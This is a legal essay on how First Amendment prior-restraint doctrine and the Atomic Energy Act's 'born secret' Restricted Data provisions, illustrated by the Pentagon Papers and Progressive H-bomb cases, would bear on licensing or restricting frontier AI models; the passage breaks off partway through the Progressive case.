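# The First Amendment, the Atomic Energy Act's Ban on Disclosing Nuclear Information, and Licensing of Frontier AI Models

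## What a prior restraint is and how courts test one

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press." Courts apply it especially strictly to government measures that stop a communication before it happens. Two such measures could affect artificial intelligence. The Atomic Energy Act already restricts what people may disclose about nuclear weapons, including facts that no government ever held, and it might cover a chatbot that explained such facts to a user. The second measure, proposed in several versions, would require developers to get official permission before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk, describes a scheme that would require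 separate approvals for training a model, publishing it and offering it as a service.

Most commercial models stay on the developer's servers. A user types a prompt into a website, or a program sends one through an interface called an API, and the servers return output such as text or code. Some developers instead publish the model weights, the learned numbers that, with suitable software, make up a working model. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A government can cut off access through servers by ordering one company to switch off its service, but no company can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

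### Stopping speech and punishing it afterwards

A prior restraint is a government order or permit requirement that stops communication before it occurs. Subsequent punishment is a criminal or civil penalty imposed afterward. The Supreme Court had to distinguish the two in 1993, in a case about a Minnesota businessman who owned 13 adult bookshops. Casebriefs' *Alexander v. United States*, a summary for law students, reports that he was convicted on 17 counts of obscenity, based on the sale of four magazines and three videotapes, and three counts of racketeering. His penalty included the forfeiture of all his businesses.

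Alexander argued that the government had imposed a prior restraint by seizing his whole stock of books and films, most of which no court had found obscene. The Court rejected the argument, according to *Alexander v. United States (1993)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. The Court defined a prior restraint as an administrative or judicial order that forbids particular communications in advance. The forfeiture order did not forbid Alexander to sell or publish anything in the future. He could open another shop and stock the same lawful titles, so long as he did not pay for them with the proceeds of his crimes. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that destroying a large lawful business over seven items suppresses speech just as surely as forbidding it in advance. The majority's narrow definition remains the usual starting point.

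Under this definition, the same provision of the Atomic Energy Act can face two different constitutional tests, depending on how the government chooses to enforce it. The threat of prison for a disclosure counts as subsequent punishment, however strongly it deters people from speaking. An injunction (a court order to do or not to do something) that enforces the provision against one publisher counts as a prior restraint.

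### Why the timing matters

The distinction between prior restraint and later punishment is older than the Constitution. English governments once required printers to obtain a licence. After that system ended, the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as freedom from "previous restraints upon publications", though a publisher could still be punished for printing something unlawful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted this definition and treated the prevention of previous restraints as the chief purpose of press freedom. It also accepted the standard criticism of Blackstone, that a right to publish would mean little if the government could then jail people for harmless publications. Modern law limits both prior restraint and later punishment, but it limits prior restraint more severely.

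One reason is that a prior restraint suppresses speech before anyone has adequately determined that the First Amendment leaves it unprotected. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* quotes the Supreme Court calling this the "special vice" of a prior restraint. In a prosecution, the public has already read the article, and the government has to persuade a jury that publishing it was a crime. Under an injunction, the material may stay sealed in court files, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judge was right. Speech can also lose its value during the litigation, even if the speaker eventually wins.

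The other reason is that a person who violates an injunction usually cannot defend against a contempt charge by showing that the injunction was unconstitutional, although a person prosecuted for violating a statute can usually raise that defense. Under what lawyers call the collateral bar rule, the person must challenge the injunction directly, by asking a court to lift it or by appealing, and must obey it in the meantime.

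The Federal Judicial Center's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (2020) recounts the leading example, which comes from the civil rights movement. In April 1963 an ordinance in Birmingham, Alabama, required a permit for any parade or public demonstration. Activists asked the public safety commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, for one, and he refused. City officials then went to a state judge without notifying the protesters and obtained an injunction against the demonstrations. Martin Luther King Jr., Fred Shuttlesworth and others marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. The judge refused to hear their First Amendment arguments and sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions by five votes to four, although the majority conceded that both the ordinance and the injunction might be unconstitutional.

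The rule has limits. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the majority opinion that this was not a case of a "transparently invalid" injunction or a court without jurisdiction. He added that the case would be quite different if the marchers had first challenged the order and met with delay. They had two days between the injunction and the Good Friday march but did not go to court. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied in dissent that people often test statutes by breaking them, and that the city had copied an unconstitutional ordinance into a court order to put it beyond challenge.

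Shuttlesworth's later case lends Warren's point some force. Alabama had also convicted him of breaking the ordinance itself during the Good Friday march and sentenced him to 90 days' hard labour. In 1969 the Supreme Court reversed that conviction and held the ordinance unconstitutional, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts. His conviction for breaking the injunction that enforced the ordinance still stood.

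An AI developer would face the same difference. If Congress forbade releasing a model without a licence, a developer convinced that the law was unconstitutional could release the model and challenge the law's constitutionality in its defence, at considerable risk. If a judge ordered the developer not to release it, the safe course would be to obey and appeal. An order from a government agency falls somewhere between the two, depending largely on how the underlying statute provides for court review.

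### The presumption and the troopship exception

*Near* set the basic pattern. A 1925 Minnesota law let officials ask a judge to shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The county attorney in Minneapolis used it against *The Saturday Press*, which over nine issues in 1927 had accused the police chief of graft and illicit dealings with gangsters, and the county attorney himself of failing to act. A judge permanently barred the publishers from producing any such newspaper under any title. To publish again safely, they would have had to satisfy a judge that the new paper was acceptable. Under the law, truth was a defence only if it was published with good motives and for justifiable ends.

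The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four and called the procedure "the essence of censorship". Officials who felt wronged could sue for libel after publication.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes conceded that the protection was not unlimited. In his best-known example, he wrote that nobody would question a government's power to stop a newspaper from printing when troopships will sail or how many soldiers are stationed where. He also mentioned obscene publications and incitement to violence. These exceptions were not necessary to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts as a holding would. Later judges have nevertheless built on the troopship example. It is persuasive because the information is specific, an enemy can act on it at once, and the loss of a ship cannot be reversed. Many national security secrets lack at least one of these features, because they help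 an adversary only after years of further work or only in combination with other information.

### The Pentagon Papers

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court tested the exception against real secrets. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam, about 7,000 pages long, and had begun to publish parts of it. The government asked the courts to stop them. The Supreme Court moved quickly, receiving the *Times*'s petition on June 24, hearing argument on June 26 and ruling on June 30. Even so, according to Justice William Douglas, temporary orders had held up publication for more than a week.

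The newspapers won by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, the Court said that any system of prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", that the government must justify the restraint, and that the government had failed to do so. The Court did not say what justification would have been enough. Only the nine separate opinions address that question, and they disagree widely.

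| Justices | Vote | When a court may stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | For the newspapers | Never, where the press publishes news |
| Brennan | For the newspapers | Only on proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart and White | For the newspapers | Only if disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people |
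| Marshall | For the newspapers | Not where Congress has declined to give the government this power |
| Burger, Harlan and Blackmun | Against | Courts should largely defer to the responsible cabinet secretary; Burger wanted a full trial before reaching the merits |

Later courts and commentators usually treat Stewart's formula, "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", as the controlling test. They do so because, when no rationale has five votes, American courts look for the narrowest ground on which members of the majority relied, a practice the Supreme Court stated in *Marks v. United States* (1977). Stewart and White also held the deciding votes. The government could expect them to join the three dissenters if it met their test, but otherwise they would vote against it with Black, Douglas and almost certainly Brennan, making a majority of five.

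This reasoning is more reliable for counting the justices' votes than for stating what the Court held. Marshall's vote did not depend on the size of the danger. Justia concludes that at least five and perhaps six justices accepted that some prior restraints on publication would be constitutional, but that no cohesive doctrine has emerged.

Stewart's standard was hard to meet. He was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests, yet both voted for the newspapers. The government had proposed a standard of "grave and irreparable" danger, which concerns how bad the harm would be. Stewart also required that the harm be certain, follow directly from the disclosure, and follow soon. Brennan objected more sharply that the government's case rested throughout on what publication "could"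 or "might" do. He also came closest to addressing nuclear secrets. He wrote that even if modern weapons would justify suppressing "information that would set in motion a nuclear holocaust" in peacetime, the government had not alleged that publishing the Vietnam history would do anything of the kind.

Two qualifications in the Court's opinions bear directly on the Atomic Energy Act and on any future AI statute. The government had no statute authorizing its suit and relied on the President's inherent powers over foreign affairs and defence. White rejected the injunction "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", and Stewart said that if Congress passed a specific law authorizing civil proceedings of this type, courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. Neither justice said that the same test would apply under such a law. Marshall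 listed the Atomic Energy Act's penalties for communicating Restricted Data, the Act's term for secret nuclear information, among the laws Congress had passed to protect such secrets. When the government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, it could rely on that Act.

White's other qualification was that the government might still win a conviction after failing to justify an injunction. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty" in upholding convictions on facts too weak for a prior restraint. Stewart joined that opinion, and Chief Justice Warren Burger generally agreed with much of what White said about penal sanctions. The government never prosecuted either newspaper. Under White's reasoning, an AI company that defeated an order to withhold a model or an answer could still be prosecuted for releasing the model or giving the answer.

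### Alternatives and effectiveness

Besides weighing how likely and how serious the harm is, a court has to ask whether a restraint is needed and whether it would work. The U.S. Supreme Court made these questions a regular part of the inquiry in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). The case arose from the murder of six members of one family in October 1975 in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. A trial judge feared that news reports would make an impartial jury impossible, so he ordered the press not to report the suspect's confession and several other facts until the court had chosen a jury.

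The Court examined three matters:

1. How much publicity there would be, and what it would do. The judge could reasonably expect intense coverage, but his view of its effect on future jurors was speculative.
2. Whether measures short of a restraint would protect the trial. Courts can postpone a trial, move it elsewhere or question jurors closely, and the Nebraska courts had made no finding that such steps would fail.
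3. Whether the order would achieve its purpose. The judge's authority stopped at the limits of his territory, and in a small town rumours would travel by word of mouth in any case.

The Court reversed the order. According to *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a background page by the CECC, a US government commission, Burger's opinion left open the possibility that some future threat to a fair trial would be certain enough to justify a restraint. Brennan would have held that courts may never use such orders to protect a trial.

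These three factors come from a case about juries, but they apply fairly easily to secrets. In 1971 White had already noted that unauthorised people held copies of the Vietnam history and that an injunction would probably not prevent the damage. A judge asked to stop the release of model weights would ask whether similar weights were already available, and whether safeguards or limited access would deal with the danger.

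*Nebraska Press* is harder to reconcile with Stewart's formula on probability. Burger borrowed a test from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which a court considers whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the restriction. A very large harm can therefore make up for a lower probability under Hand's test, but not under Stewart's, which requires that the harm "surely" result. The difference doesn't matter for most newspaper stories, because the government loses under either test. But it could decide a case in which officials feared a catastrophe they could not show to be likely, and some arguments for restricting advanced AI rest on that kind of fear. The Supreme Court has not said which test applies in such a case.

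### Orders against particular speech and permit requirements

The Minneapolis, Vietnam and Nebraska cases all involved orders against identified speakers. When the government seeks an injunction, the speaker is free to publish until a judge acts, and the government has to start the lawsuit and explain what is wrong with the particular publication. Under a permit requirement, everyone must apply, including the many applicants whose speech is harmless, and no one may speak until an official approves. A failure to act on an application therefore has the same effect as a refusal.

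Historically, permit requirements have been considered worse than injunctions. The encyclopedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* describes requiring official approval before publication as the least tolerable way to regulate expression, and treats orders against specific publications as the harder theoretical question. The four dissenters in *Near* relied on this history. They argued that Blackstone had objected to licensing officials, and that an injunction issued by a judge after a hearing was different.

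A permit rule, however, can be easier to defend than an injunction. Cities can require permits for parades without proving that each parade would cause irreparable damage to the nation. Courts judge a licensing scheme mostly by its design, asking whether clear standards bind the official and whether the scheme has the procedural safeguards that FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* traces to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship.

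Mark and Scher base their assessment of AI policy on this difference. They call an order classifying AI research a "classic" prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the government meets Stewart's test. They consider a rule that developers must obtain approval before releasing a model an "administrative" prior restraint, which they think courts would probably permit. A 1971 footnote by Brennan gives reason to doubt the second prediction. He refused to apply the film cases to the Vietnam history because they rested on the premise that obscenity has no constitutional protection, and the history plainly was protected. If a court regarded a model's release as fully protected speech, it might reject an approval rule even if the procedures were good.

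### Coverage and levels of scrutiny

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies. Lawyers call this the question of "coverage," which is separate from how strongly the Amendment protects an activity it covers. Many activities carried out in words are not covered. For example, two executives who agree by telephone to raise their prices together have only talked, but an antitrust court will not ask whether the ban on price-fixing satisfies the First Amendment. When an activity is not covered, a law restricting it generally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which nearly every law has.

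The First Amendment does not forbid all regulation of the speech it covers. A court may uphold a rule if a sufficient government interest supports it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains. How strong that interest must be depends largely on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral.

A content-based rule treats speech differently because of its subject or message. Gilbert, Arizona, for example, allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to events such as church services. Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the town defended its sign code as a way to keep streets attractive and traffic safe. The Supreme Court held that the code failed strict scrutiny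 because political signs can clutter streets and distract drivers as much as signs for a church service can.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which apply regardless of what a speaker says. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, so that concerts would not disturb the neighbours. Under strict scrutiny, the city would also have had to prove that no less restrictive method existed.

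An AI rule could be content-based or content-neutral. A ban on outputs that explain a listed subject looks content-based on its face. A limit on the computing power a developer may use for training does not refer to the content of the model's outputs. A licence that depends on dangerous-capability tests is harder to classify, because the government could argue that the tests measure what the model can do, and the developer could argue that they measure the content of its outputs.

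### The order of the questions

A court reviewing either scheme would probably work through four questions, though judges sometimes skip to a later question when its answer would settle the case.

1. Is the activity speech? The answer may differ for a chatbot's output, for the weights and for the act of running a model on a server. If the First Amendment does not cover the activity, the constitutional argument over free speech ends here.
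2. Is the rule a prior restraint? An injunction against a disclosure is one, and a criminal penalty after the fact is not. A licence requirement needs closer study, since the government licenses many businesses that also happen to communicate.
3. Which test applies? An order that forbids particular content meets the heavy presumption, and in a national security case probably Stewart's formula. A licensing scheme for speech has to satisfy the rules on standards and procedure. For an ordinary statute enforced by later punishment, the choice is usually between strict and intermediate scrutiny.
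4. Has the government met the test? Here the outcome depends on evidence about the particular model or disclosure, and on how far judges trust officials who say that they cannot reveal everything they know. Brennan and Harlan disagreed about exactly this in 1971. Brennan insisted that the executive lay the basis for its claim before the court, while Harlan would have asked only whether the subject fell within the President's foreign relations power and whether the responsible secretary had personally considered the matter.

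## What the Atomic Energy Act forbids people to disclose

The Atomic Energy Act makes information secret because of its subject, whereas under most US secrecy rules information becomes secret when an official decides it should be. The Act defines a category called Restricted Data, makes it a crime to disclose it with a guilty state of mind, and lets the government ask a judge to stop a disclosure in advance. Lawyers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether the category includes ideas that private people work out for themselves.

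### The definition and the born-secret reading

The Act is in title 42 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Section 2014(y), which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page reproduces, defines Restricted Data as "all data" concerning any of three subjects:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials;
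3. using such material to generate energy.

The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 2162. It applies regardless of who produced the information, whether its release would do harm, or whether someone has already published it.

Section 2162, the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, requires officials to declassify data that "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials can also move some data out of the Restricted Data category without making it public. Data that relates mainly to the military use of weapons, for example, can become Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Congress gave these powers to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that it abolished in the 1970s, and the Energy Department now decides what to declassify.

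The born-secret reading follows from the definition and its single exception. Suppose an engineer with no government ties works out something new about weapon design. The idea is data concerning the design of atomic weapons, and no official has declassified it because none has seen it, so it is Restricted Data from the moment the engineer thinks of it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, explains the rationale: a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs control before anyone can review it.

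Presidents regulate other national security secrets by executive order, where the default is the opposite of the Act's. President Carter's 1978 order generally barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it.

In practice the category is smaller than the words "all data" suggest, because officials can declassify whole topics as well as single documents. In August 1948 the Commission declassified mathematics, instrumentation and most physical and biological research, except work that involved fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Its general manager, K. E. Fields, told Congress in 1956 that new information in a declassified area is not born classified. Under a 1972 rule, work on certain new methods of separating isotopes also stays unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for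 producing practical quantities of nuclear material.

### The 1946 and 1954 Acts

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept all its work secret, including its existence. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have relaxed this secrecy. It favoured the free circulation of basic science and would have let a new commission restrict only "related technical information", within the limits of the Espionage Act.

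The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts how the bill changed over the next four months. News broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee also gave up trying to separate basic science from technique. One witness had told the senators that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". In April 1946 the committee changed the title of the information section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and wrote the first definition of Restricted Data. The bill became law on August 1.

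By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share some nuclear information with allies. The 1954 Act gave companies access to Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. It also relaxed the test for declassification. Under the 1946 Act the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. The new test, "undue risk", let officials accept some risk in exchange for a benefit. Congress kept the definition of Restricted Data nearly unchanged, but added the word "design" to the part on weapons. It left out a clause from a House bill that would have ended the restriction on data after three years unless the Commission found that the data still needed protection.

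Congress has since made only small changes to these provisions. In 2013 it let officials return some transferred information to the Restricted Data category, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section after it. That power covers information that stayed secret after its transfer, not data that officials have declassified for publication. In 1980 the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, doubted that officials could reclaim such declassified data. Congress has not amended section 2162 since 2013, although in December 2025 it moved a related provision on reviewing old documents to another title of the Code.

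### The offences

Four sections of the Act create the main crimes. The table gives their current terms, from *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code.

| Section | Forbidden act | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a), communication | Communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
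| 2274(b), communication | The same | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 10 years and $50,000 |
| 2275, receipt | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life and $100,000 |
| 2276, tampering | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying Restricted Data documents used in certain nuclear production or research | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life and $20,000 |
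| 2277, disclosure by insiders | Communicating Restricted Data to someone not authorised to have it | Acting knowingly, with at least reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 and no prison term |

Section 2277 applies to current and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and the employees of contractors and licensees. It also applies to anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data. The penalty is light because prosecutors don't have to prove any link to an injury or a foreign country. A general statute on fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, can raise the maximum for an individual convicted of a felony to $250,000. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276.

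Section 2274(b) matters most for a writer or company with no government ties. A person can violate it without intending harm if they have reason to believe that the data will help a foreign nation, and the text makes no exception for allies. But the wording is "will be utilized", so the mere possibility that a hostile reader might find the information should not be enough. The section also doesn't mention publishing. Two law professors, Edgar and Schmidt, searched the legislative history in 1973 and found nothing on whether publishing something for the general public counts as communicating it to "any individual or person".

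Congress has changed the penalties several times. In 1969 it abolished the death penalty for these crimes. In 1999 it raised the fine under section 2274(b) from $10,000 to $500,000, five times the fine for the more serious offence in section 2274(a). A year later it cut the fine to $50,000. The April 2026 release of the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* has the same penalties.

The Act does not punish people for merely possessing Restricted Data, as Energy Department witnesses confirmed to a House subcommittee in 1980. Someone who works out a secret alone and tells nobody therefore commits no crime. The House Committee on Government Operations added that the government cannot require private citizens to submit their work for clearance merely because they think it may contain Restricted Data.

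### Injunctions and unclassified information

Section 2280 lets the government act before a disclosure. If officials judge that someone is about to violate the Act, or a regulation or order under it, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction. The court may grant one if officials show that the person is about to commit the violation.

Congress wrote section 2280 as a general enforcement tool, and it also applies to a company about to break a reactor safety rule. It does not require proof of the "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" that Justice Stewart demanded in the Pentagon Papers case. A court that followed Stewart would have to draw that requirement from the Constitution. The government used section 2280 against a publisher in United States v. The Progressive, the only case to test the ban in court.

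Section 2168, which Congress added in 1981, lets the Energy Secretary forbid the unauthorised dissemination of some unclassified nuclear information. This information covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, their physical security, and weapon designs that officials have already declassified. The Secretary must first find that release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making the illegal production of weapons, or theft or sabotage, significantly more likely. The restrictions must be the minimum needed. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for a violation.

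This is nearly the opposite of the born-secret approach, because information isn't controlled until an official makes a finding about harm. The department's regulations also limit the rule to government information, so it doesn't cover what a private person works out independently.

### Ideas worked out in private

The government's best argument that the Act covers private ideas is the text. "All data" is not limited by source, and section 2274 begins with "whoever". When Congress wanted to reach only insiders, it listed them, as in section 2277. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, courts should also infer Congress's intent from the words of the definitions, which makes it harder to argue that Congress meant something narrower than it wrote.

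Justice Department lawyers were nevertheless unsure whether the Act covered private work. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant it to, but that adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" would remove all doubt. The Commission passed his letter to the responsible congressional committee, which took no action.

The issue came back in the 1960s, when companies began their own research on enriching uranium. Commission staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, under which anyone who wanted to share privately developed Restricted Data would have needed a permit. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to take such a drastic step. He went through the Act section by section:

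- The instruction to "control the dissemination" of Restricted Data is a statement of policy and grants no power.
- The Act makes contractors and licensees promise in writing to protect Restricted Data, which implies that the Commission has no hold over people who have signed nothing.
- The power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covers data that people receive through activities the Act authorises, and a private inventor has received nothing.

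Barrett conceded that the definition, if read alone, could cover private data, and that the criminal provisions could too. His argument is therefore stronger against a permit system than against a prosecution. Franklin Parks, the Commission lawyer who answered him, admitted that the objections had "substantial merit" but replied that Congress's overriding concern when it wrote the Act in 1946 was to protect the secret of the bomb.

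The legislative history supports both men to some extent. The New York City Bar Association studied it in 1967 and reported that Congress had never clearly considered the control of private data, because important private research began only after 1954. The association called the definition "fragile support" for so large a limit on private rights. But in the 1946 hearings, Secretary of War Robert Patterson had complained that the Espionage Act did not stop people from communicating military information "discovered or developed by private persons". The senators then stopped relying on the Espionage Act and wrote a category of their own. That is some evidence that they meant to close the gap Patterson described, though they did not explain the change in those terms.

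The 1954 Act provides two more pieces of evidence for the government. It required anyone who made an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to report it or apply for a patent, so Congress did expect some private discoveries. Congress also re-enacted the definition almost word for word after a witness told the responsible committee in 1953 that all atomic data was "born secret" and should be "born free". But the witness was mainly complaining about secrecy in the reactor industry, and Congress could have kept the definition without thinking about lone inventors.

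The Commission never issued Part 26. It revised the draft repeatedly to meet objections based on the statute and the First Amendment, and in January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for more study. The Commission went back to negotiating contracts that bound companies to secrecy without paying them. It had long relied on persuasion. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. According to Quist, four companies gave up private enrichment research in the 1960s at the Commission's request. Because people usually complied, courts almost never had to rule on whether the Commission was right about the law.

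The Energy Department adopted the Commission's reading and told Congress in 1980 that the born-classified concept was as vital as it had been after the Second World War. But it has since limited its own use of the power. Under a 1998 rule in 10 CFR part 1045, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must make the decision "personally and in writing" without delegating it. A Secretary first used this procedure on June 26, 2001, to classify information about a laser process for separating isotopes.

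The more natural reading of the rule is that private information stays unclassified until the Secretary signs a determination. If the information were secret from birth, it is hard to see what the signature would add. A defendant who spoke before the Secretary signed would surely make this argument. The department could answer that the signature only confirms a status the information already had. Even if the department is right, it would be harder to prove without a determination that the speaker had reason to expect harm.

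The House Committee on Government Operations examined these questions in 1980 and reserved judgment, but warned that the department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" law if the government chose not to prosecute after losing control of a secret. Representative Paul McCloskey went further in a separate statement, arguing that officials were using the threat of prosecution to keep scientists quiet even though they conceded that a prosecution would probably fail. When he put much the same point to Fygi at a hearing, Fygi replied that it "may very well be true" but denied that it was deliberate policy.

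The government has the stronger argument based on the Act's text alone. But American courts often read a statute narrowly when a broad reading would raise serious constitutional doubts, and they would have good reason to do so here. A court could apply the criminal provisions to a private person who passes a design to a foreign government, yet refuse to read the Act as generally requiring people to get a permit for private thought.

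### A textbook, a student's design and a compilation

Everything in a university textbook on nuclear reactors concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, so it falls within the definition. Its author can publish it because officials have declassified the topics it covers. Publishing was harder in the 1950s, before officials had released much reactor technology. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that outsiders dared not publish anything except what they knew "to be stale", because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was open. An ordinary textbook carries little risk today, but the Act has no exception for teaching, so a chapter that went beyond the declassified topics would be Restricted Data even if its purpose were purely academic.

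A 1976 term paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, is a harder case. Phillips, supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, used public sources to design an atomic bomb. Officials had presumably declassified much of what he read, but not the conclusions he drew from it. On the born-secret reading, any new conclusion about the bomb's design was Restricted Data as soon as he reached it.

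Phillips still committed no crime by writing the paper, since the Act doesn't punish possession. He did communicate it to an "individual or person" when he gave it to Dyson, but a student who hands coursework to his professor has little reason to believe that the professor will use it to injure the country or help a foreign one. The government did not prosecute him. If Phillips had sold the paper to a foreign official, section 2274(b) would easily have covered the sale, and 2274(a) might have too. For people outside the government, whether a disclosure is a crime depends mostly on what the speaker intends or has reason to believe.

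Two years later, a Harvard student, Dmitri Rotow, found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos, the town beside the government's weapons laboratory. He wrote a paper about it, and the Energy Department classified the paper. In 1979 he returned to the library for the American Civil Liberties Union and copied another document, which officials had declassified by mistake. A reader in a public library has no way of knowing that a document was released through a clerical error, but according to Fygi it remains Restricted Data, because only a senior official can declassify the information in it.

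The last case is a compilation of facts that have all already appeared in print. The writer can rely on *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had drawn them from magazines, catalogues, exhibits and conversations, and the court reversed because these sources were open to anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" the information. But the court was interpreting the Espionage Act, which punishes the disclosure of information relating to the national defence. The Atomic Energy Act has its own definition of the information it covers, with no exception for published information.

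The writer's better argument is that officials have already declassified each fact, so combining the facts adds nothing secret. The government can reply that the combination is itself new data about a design, and that nobody has declassified it. The word "data" could support either argument. A writer who relies partly on leaks has a weaker argument, because leaking a fact does not declassify it, and the individual facts may still be Restricted Data.

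McCloskey introduced a bill that would have settled the point. It would have narrowed the definition to exclude lawfully published data and anything derived from it, and it would have required proof that a private citizen specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress has adopted neither change.

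## United States v. The Progressive, the one court test of the ban

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, not to print parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He acted under section 2280, the Atomic Energy Act's injunction provision. The magazine remained under court order for about six months, until others had published similar material and the government dropped the case. The government had based its argument on the claim that the author put together a secret from sources open to anyone, not on a leak, so the lawsuit directly tested the born-secret reading.

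### The article and the temporary order

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner who had taken only a few college science courses. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalled that he wanted a diagram and a model of the bomb for his lectures, with a company logo on each major part. He learned from a 1976 book by a former director of a weapons laboratory that the central design idea was not yet public. He collected encyclopedia articles, including ones by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on the original design. Their explanations differed, and he spent a few months filling in the gaps. He also interviewed weapons scientists, according to Wilson (2021) in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

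Secrecy News (2021) reports that Wellerstein devotes a chapter to Morland and two other "anti-secrecy" activists who defied or got around the controls. Morland and the magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Morland wrote that they knew of the conflict between the Act and the First Amendment and were willing to provoke a test case.

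The magazine provoked the lawsuit by asking the government to check the article. The findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) give the dates. On February 27, Day sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department's general counsel called the magazine on March 1 and asked it not to publish that material. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order, and the government sued the following day.

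The first judge assigned to the lawsuit disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a court can hold a fuller hearing. According to Morland, Warren had not read the article. Warren said he would want to think for a long time before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

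### The affidavits and the injunction

Both sides asked for more time, and Warren moved the hearing from March 16 to March 26. The evidence consisted of affidavits, or sworn written statements. The Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, swore that publication would increase the spread of hydrogen bombs and "irreparably impair" national security. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, predicted that it would substantially increase the risk of that spread. Bethe's affidavit impressed Warren most. Bethe wrote that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

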